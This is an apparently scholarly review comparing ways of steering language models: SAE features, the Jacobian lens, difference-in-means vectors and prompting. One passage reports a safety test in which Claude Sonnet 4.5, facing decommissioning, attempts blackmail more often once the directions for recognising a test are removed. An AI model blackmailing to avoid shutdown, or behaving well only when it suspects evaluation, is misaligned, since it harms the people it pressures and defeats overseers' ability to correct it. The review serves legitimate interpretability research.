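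The output score also relies on a single prompt. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) argues that researchers should measure how consistent a feature's effects are across contexts, because the same edit can have different effects on different inputs. In Liu and colleagues' AxBench test, choosing features using the agent's descriptions gave better steering than filtering by output score.

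### Labels from Stack Exchange

Jørgensen and Hansen replace Neuronpedia's automatic labels with tags from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums whose users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They took posts and comments from eleven forums, including cooking, law, physics and sports, and looked for features of Gemma-2-9B that predict the tags.

For each post, they compute the share of tokens on which a feature is active. If the share exceeds a threshold τ, the feature "predicts" the tag. They count true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN), and score the match with a calibrated F1:

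F1ᶜ = max over τ of 2TP / (2TP + c·FP + FN)

c = (1 − π₀)π / (π₀(1 − π))

Here π is the share of posts with the tag, and π₀ is a constant that Jørgensen and Hansen set to 0.001. Ordinary F1 has c = 1, which makes scores for common and rare tags hard to compare. With the calibration, every tag is scored as if it appeared on one post in a thousand.

For example, suppose 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball", so c is about 10. Feature A is active on 60 of the tagged posts and 5 others, and feature B on 90 of the tagged posts and 60 others. Their ordinary F1 scores are almost equal, at 0.73 and 0.72, but with the calibration A scores 0.57 and B only 0.23.

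False positives are common in this dataset because people often mention a topic without tagging it. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that cautious features are still preferred because the heavy penalty raises the threshold, so that the match depends on posts mainly about the topic and ignores passing mentions.

They then drop tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with output scores below 0.001, and keep the 50 best feature-tag pairs. They tuned these settings on layer 32 with seven of the forums. They did not use layer 17 or the chemistry, cooking, computer science and politics forums for tuning, so results on these test whether the method generalises.

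For each pair, the steered model answered 20 instructions at each of 20 clamping values from 100 to 575. Jørgensen and Hansen used some of the answers to choose the best value for each feature and the rest to score it, then repeated this with different splits. At both layers, features from several forums scored close to LoRA's AxBench result of about 0.6. Prompting with the same tags did better overall, but most of the gap disappeared on the concept grade alone, which ignores relevance and fluency.

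The same method did not steer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct well with a public set of Llama SAEs. Arad and colleagues also tested only Gemma models, so it is unclear how far the rebuttal applies to other models.

### Matching answers that scored zero

Jørgensen and Hansen also found answers that expressed a concept even though the judge gave them a concept grade of zero. With a "cavalry" feature turned up, the model explained the ambiguous sentence "The chicken is ready to eat" by talking about a hungry horse. With a "training" feature, it filled a text drawing of a house with the word "hypertrophy", the term for muscle growth. With a "spain" feature, it wrote code with a comment in Spanish, and with an ornithology feature, it described Walt Disney as a "mousey-looking bird" who grew up among finches.

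Such mistakes make SAEs look worse than they are, but correcting them would not always change the overall score. The drawing also got zero for fluency and the Spanish code got zero for relevance, so both would still score zero overall. The horse and the bird would score at least 1.

It is also unclear whether the judge treats SAEs worse than other methods. In a small trial, Danish bachelor students sometimes gave higher grades than the judge did, but Jørgensen and Hansen found no clear evidence of bias.

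### Features, labels or strength

Jørgensen and Hansen changed several things at once, so their improvement could come from better features, simpler labels or better steering strengths. They separated some of these explanations with an ablation, removing parts of the method one at a time. They gave the selected features their original Neuronpedia labels and compared them with random features with Neuronpedia labels. The selected features steered better, even when the selection did not use the output score. Better features therefore seem to matter, although features for popular forum topics may also have more accurate labels or represent easier concepts.

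Simpler labels also helped. A one-word tag such as "baseball" is easier to follow and to grade than many automatic labels, and prompting also scored higher with the tags than with Neuronpedia's labels. LoRA might have scored higher with the tags too, but Jørgensen and Hansen took its scores from AxBench, which used other concepts. The claim that SAEs match LoRA therefore rests on comparing SAEs on easier labels with LoRA on harder ones.

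The strength of the edit probably explains less. Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench applied one strength to all features, but Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, write that it chose a strength for each concept. If they are right, Jørgensen and Hansen's method of choosing strengths differed only in using more answers. Their random Neuronpedia features also scored about as badly as the SAEs in AxBench, which suggests that choosing the strength carefully doesn't make up for a poor feature.

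The output score improved results only modestly. This surprised Jørgensen and Hansen, because without the score their method selects features only by their correlation with tags, and correlated features may not affect the output.

Other ways of selecting features by correlation have worked much less well. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) examined features with the largest regression coefficients. The coefficients were about 130 to 400 times as large as the effects of steering, and they had the wrong sign for 21 to 50% of pairs, depending on the setting. Steering with these features changed the probability of the answer by a median of less than 0.1%. Jørgensen and Hansen may have succeeded because of their strict matching, or because broad topics are easier to steer toward than particular answers.

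Choosing a single feature may also be wrong when an SAE splits a concept among several. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their SAE with 1 million features, and eleven narrower ones in the SAE with 34 million. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best way to steer, and suggests including related features split from the same concept.

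### Whether interpretable SAEs steer better

If good labels are what SAEs lack, SAEs whose features are easier to interpret should steer better. Wang and colleagues tested this by training 90 SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B, with five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability by having a language model describe each feature from examples and then predict which new texts would activate it. They measured steering with an AxBench-style test on 100 features from each SAE.

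Across all the SAEs, the rankings by interpretability and by steering performance had a Kendall correlation of 0.298. Kendall's coefficient is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE in a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The correlation was strongest in the sparsest SAEs. It was 0.54 with about 50 active features per token and 0.18 with 320. With 520 and 820, it was slightly negative, but not significantly so.

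In Jørgensen and Hansen's ablation, their method worked about equally well with SAEs of high and low sparsity. This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' result, but the two studies tested different things. Wang and colleagues measured whether an SAE's average interpretability predicts how well it steers on average. Jørgensen and Hansen picked the best-matching features from each SAE, and a dictionary with many poor features can still contain 50 good ones. Jørgensen and Hansen's sparsest SAEs also had only about 10 active features per token, well below the range that Wang and colleagues studied.

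Wang and colleagues also propose a way to select features that ignores labels. For the k most likely next tokens, they compute

C = −(1/k) Σ log p(token)

with and without the feature amplified, and prefer features that change C the most in either direction. This measures how much a feature changes the model's confidence in its top predictions, without asking whether the new predictions have anything to do with the concept. It nevertheless did better than the output score:

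| Features | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

These results support the claim that many SAE features hardly affect the output, and extend it to a Qwen model. The exact gains are less certain because Wang and colleagues tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the one that steered best. Even after selection, the scores are far below those of trained vectors on similar tests.

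They conclude from a correlation of −0.069 that interpretability no longer matters among the features that steer best. However, the correlation is between interpretability and the percentage improvement from selection, not the final steering score. An SAE that already steers fairly well has less room for a large percentage gain, so the result does not show that interpretability is useless for finding good features.

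### Concepts that an SAE lacks

Better selection cannot help if the dictionary has no suitable feature. Claude 3 Sonnet can name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. Rare concepts are the most likely to be missing. An SAE had about an even chance of having a feature for a concept whose frequency in the training data was roughly one divided by the SAE's number of working features. By this estimate, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion working features, whereas their largest SAE had about 12 million.

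A combination of features can sometimes stand in for a missing one. Templeton and colleagues note that "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. But this does not always work for behaviours. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* describes an attempt to rebuild a steering vector for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user says, from a few SAE features. In Phi-3 Mini, the original vector made the model endorse eating candy for every meal. A version rebuilt from three features made it write "Yes, I agree" and then argue that the diet was a bad idea. In two generations of Gemma models, no small set of features reproduced the vector's effect.

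Testing SAEs only on concepts they contain, using the best features, is a reasonable way to find out whether SAE directions can steer at all, and the evidence from Gemma suggests that some can. These tests are less informative for someone who needs to steer toward a particular concept, because the concepts were selected to suit the SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen kept the tags that best matched a feature, and Arad and colleagues dropped concepts whose features had weak effects. AxBench tested trained vectors without this kind of selection.

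Relying on labelled posts also weakens the SAE's main practical advantage, which is that it needs no labels. A single tagged dataset can label many features at once, but the same posts could be used to compute a difference in means for every tag, including tags that match no feature. A fairer test would fix the list of concepts in advance, give every method the same examples, and count a missing feature as a failure. Bhalla and colleagues came close to this by choosing ten topics before looking for features, but they picked the features by their labels, the practice that defenders of SAEs blame for the poor results.

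## The case for a lens built from the effects of edits

The logit lens and the tuned lens estimate what a model is about to predict, given its activation at some layer. But someone who wants to edit that activation needs to know what the later layers will do with the change. On this view, a tool for editing should be built from the effects of edits. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes such a tool, the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic released in July 2026.

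Their experiments ran on commercial Claude models, unlike most of the work described so far. The results give good evidence that J-lens directions can change what a model reasons about. However, an experiment on a small open model suggests that these directions may not be the best way to make a model say a particular word.

### From small changes to word directions

When one number in an activation changes slightly, every number in the final layer's activation may change too. A Jacobian is the matrix that records these rates of change. Each Jacobian describes one prompt and one pair of positions: the token t where the change happens and the token t′ where its effect appears. The J-lens averages over all of them:

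Jₗ = average of ∂h_L(t′) / ∂hₗ(t), over prompts and over all positions with t′ ≥ t

Attention lets a change at one token affect later tokens, so the average covers what the model might output later as well as its next token. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, but in their tests the lens beat the logit and tuned lenses with only 10 passages. Most of the computation goes into the backward passes through the network, one per passage for every coordinate of the activation.

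The readout adds one multiplication to the logit lens:

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(Jₗh))

Replacing Jₗ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens again.

The same matrix gives a direction for writing. A small change δ at layer l changes the final activation by about Jₗδ. If u_w is the unembedding row for the word w, and we ignore the final normalisation, the word's score changes by

u_w · (Jₗδ) = (Jₗᵀu_w) · δ

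For a δ of a given length, this is largest when δ points along the word's J-lens direction, Jₗᵀu_w. The readout scores the word with the same vector, so a simple push toward a word needs no pseudo-inverse.

Suppose that in the coffee-and-tea model, later layers add half of the second coordinate to the first. The J-lens direction for "coffee" is then (1, 0.5). A step of length 1 along it raises the coffee score by about 1.12 and the tea score by about 0.45, so coffee gains about 0.67 on tea. A step of the same length along the logit lens direction, (1, 0), raises the coffee score by only 1 but doesn't change the tea score, so coffee gains more on tea. This can happen because the J-lens direction is defined to raise one word's score as much as possible, regardless of its effect on competing words.

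These side effects are at least predictable. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) shows that, to a first approximation, pushing toward one word changes the score of any other word in proportion to the dot product of the two words' J-lens directions.

### Why the tuned lens skips to the answer

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, so it can use anything in the activation that correlates with that output, including early signs of an answer the model has not yet computed.

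Gurnee and colleagues show this with a question that Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers with "red" after identifying the planet Mars. They number layers by percentage of the model's depth, from 0 to 100. The J-lens gives "color", then "Mars", then "red" as the layers go up. The tuned lens gives "red" from layer 38 onward. The logit lens finds "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but gives meaningless fragments below layer 58.

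*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a public review that Anthropic requested, uses the concept of basketball to explain how a regression differs from a derivative. A regression from activations to outputs picks up whatever usually follows when the concept is active in the model, including associations that only later layers compute. A derivative measures the effect of increasing the concept by an amount too small to trigger that further processing.

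The tuned lens has another weakness as an editing tool. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the lens's matrix was almost the identity, and its better predictions came from its constant vector. A constant doesn't affect the direction of an edit, so a tuned lens edit in those layers should be nearly the same as a logit lens edit.

Through most of the network, the J-lens predicts the model's next token worse than the logit lens or the tuned lens does. Gurnee and colleagues don't consider this a defect, because they want to find the model's intermediate steps. They tested the lenses on six sets of prompts where these steps were known but unstated, and the J-lens recovered them more often than the other two. Its lead over the logit lens was small on two sets and substantial on the other four.

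### Changing an intermediate step

The main editing experiment exchanges one concept for another. Gurnee and colleagues place the J-lens directions of the old and new concepts side by side as the columns of a matrix V. They then work out how much of each the activation contains, c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of V. Exchanging the two numbers in c gives c′, and the edited activation is

h′ = h + V(c′ − c)

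Everything perpendicular to the two directions stays the same.

One prompt is about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the J-lens shows it in the middle layers. Swapping "spider" for "ant" at every token changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the answer that fit the new word 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

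In Sonnet 4.5, swaps of the intermediate concept, such as "spider", took effect about 17% earlier than swaps of the answer, such as "8". This suggests that the first edit doesn't work merely because the direction for "spider" contains a little of the direction for "8". If it did, both swaps should start to work at the same depth. The review's author reproduced the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, but found some prompts on which the two swaps worked about equally well, so the depth argument may not hold for every question.

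The same swaps along logit lens or tuned lens directions changed the answer substantially less often in all three Claude models. Deleting the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept also changed the output about twice as much as deleting either of the other directions. These results are the most direct evidence for the J-lens as a tool for editing activations. The choice of concepts doesn't explain them, because each concept was a single token and all three lenses have a direction for every token.

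Gurnee and colleagues also compared the J-lens with difference in means. For 90 two-step questions, they built a difference-in-means direction for the unspoken concept, then separated the part that could be written as a combination of 25 J-lens directions from the remainder. The J-lens part typically accounted for only 10 to 15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer on 61% of the questions, about as often as swapping the plain J-lens directions (60%). Swapping the remainder changed the answer on 28% of the questions, and on 6% when they also stopped later layers from rebuilding the concept along its J-lens directions.

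In a simpler task, the model thought of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then named it. Swaps along J-lens directions brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 88% of trials. The J-lens part of an ordinary steering vector did so in 59% of trials and the rest of the vector in 5%, with all the changes scaled to the same length.

This may help explain why steering vectors need such large edits in Bhalla and colleagues' comparison. The J-lens part held 6 to 7% of the steering vector's variance, so it is about a quarter as long as the whole vector. If only that part matters for naming a concept, the whole vector has to be about four times as long as that part alone to have the same effect.

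### Edits that fail and behaviours that don't change

The swaps worked much better for some concepts than for others. Gurnee and colleagues tried 192 swaps on 16 kinds of question, such as what a country's capital is, covering countries, months, animals and number words. At normal strength 76 swaps succeeded, including 42 of the 48 for countries but none of the 48 for number words. At double strength 101 succeeded. Swaps mostly failed when the activation contained little of the original concept's J-lens direction, so checking the J-lens reading first can help identify edits that are unlikely to work.

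Some behaviours don't depend on these directions. After Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, swapping the J-lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" on the question's tokens changed the model's answers about the passage. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The same contrast appeared across eight passages. This J-lens swap therefore doesn't solve the problem that French posed for the older vocabulary lenses.

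Deleting J-lens directions also impairs some tasks much more than others. In one test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active directions at every token, except those for words the unedited model was likely to output next. Over the widest range of layers, this cut accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero. It hardly affected performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions or judgments of whether a text was positive or negative.

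A more targeted deletion changed what Sonnet 4.5 did in a safety test. In the test, the model acts as an email assistant and learns that an executive who is about to decommission it is having an affair. Gurnee and colleagues deleted the directions for 28 tokens, including "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". The model then wrote that the situation was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 in 180 runs.

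These tests mostly measure short answers or task accuracy, so their success rates aren't comparable with AxBench scores, which measure whether a longer text includes a requested concept while staying relevant and fluent.

### The layers in which the lens works

In Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens gives useful readings from about layer 38 to layer 92, on the scale of 0 to 100. Below that range, the directions for all words in the vocabulary lie close to a small subspace, so an edit toward one word is hard to separate from an edit toward another. Above that range, Jₗ approaches the identity matrix and the J-lens becomes almost the same as the logit lens.

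The early layers may contain no concepts of this kind, or the lens may fail to find them. Gurnee and colleagues looked for a change near layer 38 without using the lens by giving the model a blend of the input vectors for two countries. In early layers the activation reflected the blend, but from around layer 38 it switched sharply to one country or the other. This suggests that the boundary comes at least partly from the model itself.

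*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) suggests why the lens itself might fail at early layers. The lens uses a single matrix to approximate all the remaining layers, and in Qwen3-8B the matrix's error grew with the distance to the output.

### Pushing a word and swapping an entity

*MicroLens* compares the J-lens and logit lens directions on two kinds of edit in Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers. A push acts on the last token of the prompt and tries to set the next word directly:

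h′ = h + α‖h‖d_w

Here d_w is the direction for the desired word, scaled to length 1. These experiments use α = 1, so the added vector is as long as the activation.

A swap acts on an earlier token and tries to change what the model reasons from. If the prompt asks for the capital of France, the swap replaces France with Japan at the token "France" and leaves the model to work out "Tokyo":

h′ = h − (h · d_old)d_old + s|h · d_old|d_new

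The second term removes the old word, and the third adds s times as much of the new one, with s = 2.

| Task | Logit lens push works from | J-lens push works from | Best J-lens swap | Copying the whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | layer 7 | layer 28 | 73% | 99% |
| Product to company | layer 6 | layer 30 | 45% | 95% |
| Word to antonym | layer 7 | layer 22 | 0% | 80% |
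| English to French | layer 8 | layer 27 | 1% | 88% |

A push "works" when it makes the word the top prediction for at least 90% of items. The last column gives the success rate when the activation at the edited token comes from a prompt that names the new word. This rate is about the highest any single-token edit could achieve.

The logit lens direction is much better for pushes, but the J-lens direction is much better for swaps on the two factual tasks. On those tasks, logit lens swaps at the same layers succeeded for 2% and 16% of pairs. Random edits as large as the J-lens swaps succeeded for at most 1%.

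Some of the logit lens's failures in the swap comparison could come from edits that were too small rather than from a poor direction. The formula ties the size of a swap to how strongly the lens detects the old word, so a lens that barely detects it produces a very small edit. Even the J-lens swaps changed the activation by only 1 to 5% of its length.

Still, the two directions differ a great deal. For the same word, their average cosine similarity was 0.06 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 20, 0.51 at layer 27 and 0.79 at layer 33. One direction is u_w and the other is Jₗᵀu_w, so they match only when Jₗ acts roughly like the identity matrix. It comes closer to this near the output, where few layers remain to transform a change. In the middle of the network, the direction that later layers turn into "Tokyo" can differ greatly from the output direction for "Tokyo". This may be why Wu, Wang and colleagues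 could remove the output directions from their steering vectors and still switch a model's choice of tool at the middle layers.

The gap seems to close earlier in larger models. In Sonnet 4.5 the similarity reached about 0.7 by layer 58 of 100, while Gemma's was 0.31 at about the same relative depth.

J-lens pushes may fail in *MicroLens* partly because they touch only the last token of the prompt, which has no reasoning left to do and no later tokens to affect. The lack of later tokens may matter because the J-lens is defined as an average that includes effects on them. Murphy and Brostow instead push at every token from the 16th onward, so the effects of earlier pushes add up at later tokens, which fits the definition better.

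The failures on antonyms and translation have a different cause. Copying the whole activation works on these tasks, so the activation contains the information, but the J-lens doesn't isolate it. The J-lens ranks a country first or second at the country's own token from layer 1 onward, but at layer 4 it ranks the words from the antonym and translation tasks only around 200th at their own tokens. Words with more dictionary meanings tend to rank lower. *MicroLens* attributes this to averaging, because a name has much the same effect in every context, while a word like "flat", with 24 listed senses, does not. By the time the context has determined the word's meaning and the lens can read it, the model has often already passed the information needed at later tokens on to them.

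### What an average leaves out

The problem with "flat" is an example of a general objection to averaging effects across contexts. Suppose an edit raises the score of "coffee" by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half. Its average effect is zero, even though it changes the score in every context. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians it averages. They found visible differences between the average and individual Jacobians in four open models.

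They then work out which directions survive the averaging. For a direction v of length 1,

‖Jₗv‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

The first factor, a, is the average size of the effect. The other two lie between 0 and 1 and measure how well the effects agree across later tokens (ρ_τ) and across contexts (ρ_c). The J-lens therefore favours directions with large, steady and consistent effects. On held-out text, Ostrow and colleagues confirmed that the lens's leading directions were more consistent than random ones in all four models.

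Gurnee and colleagues average across prompts on purpose, to separate what a direction generally disposes the model to say from how the model uses it in a particular prompt. This makes sense for someone who wants one direction that works in many prompts, but it doesn't help someone whose edit depends on an effect specific to one context.

A second mathematical dispute concerns how different the J-lens really is from a regression. Yan and colleagues use a result called Stein's lemma. If activations h followed a Gaussian distribution and f(h) were the average of the final activations at the current and later tokens, then

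average Jacobian of f = Cov(f(h), h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

The right-hand side is the slope of the best linear regression from h to f(h). The J-lens would then be a correlational tool, and would differ from the tuned lens mainly by predicting later tokens as well as the next one. Ostrow and colleagues object that real activations are far from Gaussian, because a few values are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues accept that this causes an error and derive a formula for that error.

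An additional tool from Gurnee and colleagues, the template lens, bears on this dispute. For each of about 12,700 words, Claude wrote short passages that lead up to the word without using it. If μ_w is the average activation at the end of these passages, μ the average over all words and Σ the covariance matrix, the word's direction is

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ)

where λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. This is a difference in means with a correction for how activations normally vary, and under the assumptions of Stein's lemma it approximates the J-lens. On single-token concepts, it performed about as well as the J-lens in swaps. As a reader, however, it sometimes skipped to the answer, like the tuned lens. Measuring the effects of changes may therefore matter more for reading intermediate steps than for writing them.

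### Longer names and false positives

The J-lens has directions only for single tokens, so it can represent "Tchaikovsky" only by a fragment such as "tch". Swapping such fragments doesn't turn a question about Tchaikovsky into one about Beethoven, but swapping templates in the template lens does. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the two composers' templates, Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. Across 112 swaps, the J-lens did much worse on concepts of several tokens than on single-token ones, while the template lens did about equally well on both. But each template takes a few hundred runs of the model, and researchers have to choose the list of words in advance.

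The readings can also mislead. Gurnee and colleagues report that some of the top words make no sense to them and could be either noise or content they don't recognise. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* predicts many false positives and recommends the J-lens mainly for suggesting hypotheses. Even a correct reading can mislead, because a word may be readable at a token where the model no longer uses it, as *MicroLens* found with two-step questions.

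According to the review, errors probably do more harm in edits than in readings. If a J-lens direction only roughly matches the model's own direction for a concept, deleting it removes only part of the concept. A researcher can compensate by pushing further in the opposite direction, but this also pushes further along the wrong part of the vector.

Some of the noise may be avoidable. Yan and colleagues found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the total size of the Jacobians, and rebuilt the lens for Qwen3-8B from only the strongest 20% of pairs. Known intermediate concepts then appeared among the top ten words at about 18% more combinations of layer and token. Keeping only the strongest 1% made the readings worse than those of the original lens. They tested only the readings, so the results don't show whether the filtered directions are better for editing.

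## The case for prompting as control and edits as tests

Someone who wants a model to mention coffee can ask for that in the prompt. Prompting beat every tool in Bhalla and colleagues' comparison, and only a few trained edits have matched it on AxBench. One conclusion is that people should control models by prompting them, and edit them mainly to test whether an explanation of the model is true.

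Jørgensen and Hansen come close to this view, even though they defend SAEs. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage", which makes it less useful in production. It is valuable in research, where researchers can use it to check a feature's label. A feature may seem to represent baseball only because of a quirk in the texts used to label it. If turning the feature up makes the model write about baseball, the label probably isn't just a product of that dataset.

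Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, agree that interpretability tools should be measured against prompting and fine-tuning, and call comparing them only with each other "grading on a curve". But they separate control from testing less sharply, arguing that practical success is itself evidence that an explanation describes the model rather than an artefact of the analysis.

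### Broad goals and exact words

How far prompts beat edits depends on how specific the goal is. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, tested goals at three levels of detail. A broad goal might be to express enthusiasm, a narrower one to use celebratory emphasis, and the narrowest to use the word "hooray". They scored the answers in the same way as AxBench, but with grades from 0 to 4. On Gemma-2-9B, the averages over language features, personality and sentiment are:

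| Method | What to express | How to express it | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Difference in means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| RePS vector | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |
| Prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.02 | 3.22 | 3.12 |

Edits work as well as prompts for broad goals but much worse for exact wording, where difference in means has almost no effect. However, Xu and colleagues did not test a vocabulary lens, the tool best suited to forcing a particular word.

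In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) found a different split between steering and prompting across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. Difference-in-means vectors scored 91 out of 100 for expressing personality traits, while prompts scored 88. For imitating public figures such as Marie Curie, the vectors scored 51 and prompts scored 89. They suggest that an edit can strengthen a tendency but is less able to supply knowledge that the context hasn't already activated. Average coherence was also lower with steering, at 49 compared with about 88 for prompts. The steering average covers all trials, so some overly strong edits may have lowered it.

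### Missed hazards in patient messages

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried several tools on one task. A model reads a message about a patient and must say whether it describes a hazard that needs action, such as a drug interaction or an overdose. Of the 400 messages, 144 describe hazards. A physician wrote half, and the rest are real messages from Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes.

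Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 of the hazards and raised 40 false alarms. Steerling-8B detected 51 and raised 78 false alarms. As a concept bottleneck model, it routes computation through a layer of labelled concepts (33,732 here) that a user can overwrite.

Linear probes on Qwen's activations did far better than Qwen's answers. The best probe, at layer 23, was 96% accurate, compared with 70% for the answers. Basu and colleagues report a 53-point gap between the model's knowledge and its behavior, but they calculate it by subtracting Qwen's 45% detection rate from a different kind of score, the probe's 0.982 on the detection measure used in AxBench, where guessing gives 0.5.

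The probe's task may also have been easier than it looks. The physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless messages are real. A classifier that recognised only a message's source would score about 0.83. Probes on the first layer already scored 0.96, which suggests that wording and style explain much of the result.

Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the missed hazards:

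| Edit | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B, 20 hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B, 20 random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, 20 SAE features clamped | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, vector at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Qwen, vector at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, vector at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
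| Qwen, vector at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The Steerling-8B figures cover only the physician's messages. Raising the hazard concepts to the high end of their normal range did little better than setting them to zero, with 19 corrections and 24 losses. Almost all of the model's concept activations are close to zero, so the concept layer may contribute little to its answers.

Both Qwen vectors are differences in mean activations between hazards that the model detected and hazards that it missed. The logit lens only helped to choose layer 22, and no edit used the probe's own direction, so the experiment doesn't show how well an accurate probe or a lens would work for editing the model. At layer 23, a random direction did about as well as the vector at strength 1. At strength 5, the random direction corrected 3 errors and lost 9 detections, while the vector had a net gain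 of 10. Basu and colleagues ran out of computing budget before they could finish the random control at strength 10.

The SAE was unlikely to work. Basu and colleagues trained it on 62,662 tokens, against at least 4 billion for each Gemma Scope SAE, and about 1,455 of its features were active on each token. They clamped features to one or two times their average value on detected hazards, which is mild compared with the Golden Gate Bridge edit. They suggest that later layers compensated for the edit. Nothing changed even when they clamped random features, which could also mean that the edit was too small or never took effect.

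The scoring causes a bigger problem. A program searched each answer for phrases such as "call your doctor", but didn't count advice such as contacting "the patient's healthcare provider". With a better list of phrases, Qwen's misses fell from 79 to 39, so about half of the errors the edits were supposed to correct weren't errors. Basu and colleagues argue that this affects edited and unedited answers equally. But an edit that merely changed "the patient's provider" to "your doctor" would count as a correction. The table also leaves out harmless messages, so an edit that made Qwen call everything a hazard would get a perfect score.

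Basu and colleagues also prompted Steerling-8B to watch for signs of urgency, but left this out of their main comparison. Their results support the claim that a method that reads a model well won't necessarily correct it well, but they don't show that prompting would have done better. Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe to flag likely errors for a person to review, which requires no edit.

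### Thirty-six writing styles

Someone who controls a model in practice often wants several things at once, such as a short, formal email with bullet points. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) built difference-in-means vectors for 36 writing styles in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each vector, they chose the layer and strength that expressed the style most while keeping coherence at 75 or more out of 100, where possible.

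Bullet points, rhetorical questions, and formal and informal tone were among the easiest styles to produce in both models. Rhyme, screenplays and third-person narration were among the hardest. Subbiah and colleagues conclude that vectors work best for styles that models already tend to use and that affect the whole text.

After short questions, they applied the vectors to 125 summaries and 100 emails. Many styles became weaker, especially in summaries, though tweet style became stronger. The two settings used different judges and scales, so some of the change may come from the scoring.

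Combining vectors caused clearer losses. With two styles at once, judged on the original short questions, the results were:

| Method | Qwen: style score (change from one vector) | Qwen: coherence | Llama: style score (change from one vector) | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the overlap, then add | 46.8 (−28.5) | 36.8 | 56.5 (−15.7) | 56.0 |
| Add at different layers | 49.9 (−26.6) | 40.5 | 53.0 (−18.9) | 47.7 |
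| Average the tuned vectors | 45.4 (−29.9) | 47.9 | 52.3 (−19.9) | 65.0 |
| Average unit vectors, layer 16 | 36.5 (−40.1) | 97.0 | 46.2 (−25.7) | 94.5 |
| Average unit vectors, layer 20 | 56.4 (−20.1) | 75.9 | 49.2 (−22.7) | 87.6 |

With four styles, most methods expressed them weakly or not at all, partly because averaging four unit vectors gives each one a quarter of the total strength. Subbiah and colleagues note that the strength probably needs to rise as more vectors are added.

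They did not compare the vectors with prompts. They argue that prompts lose their effect in long conversations and that users can override them, but they tested neither claim. Their method suggests that prompts would compete well. To build each vector, they prompted the same model to write in the style and kept the answers that scored above 50 out of 100.

### Whether the comparison is fair

Jørgensen and Hansen say that the prompting baseline "can seem unfair" because developers train models precisely to follow instructions. This helps explain why prompts outperform edits, but it is a poor reason to choose an edit, since anyone who uses the model already benefits from that training.

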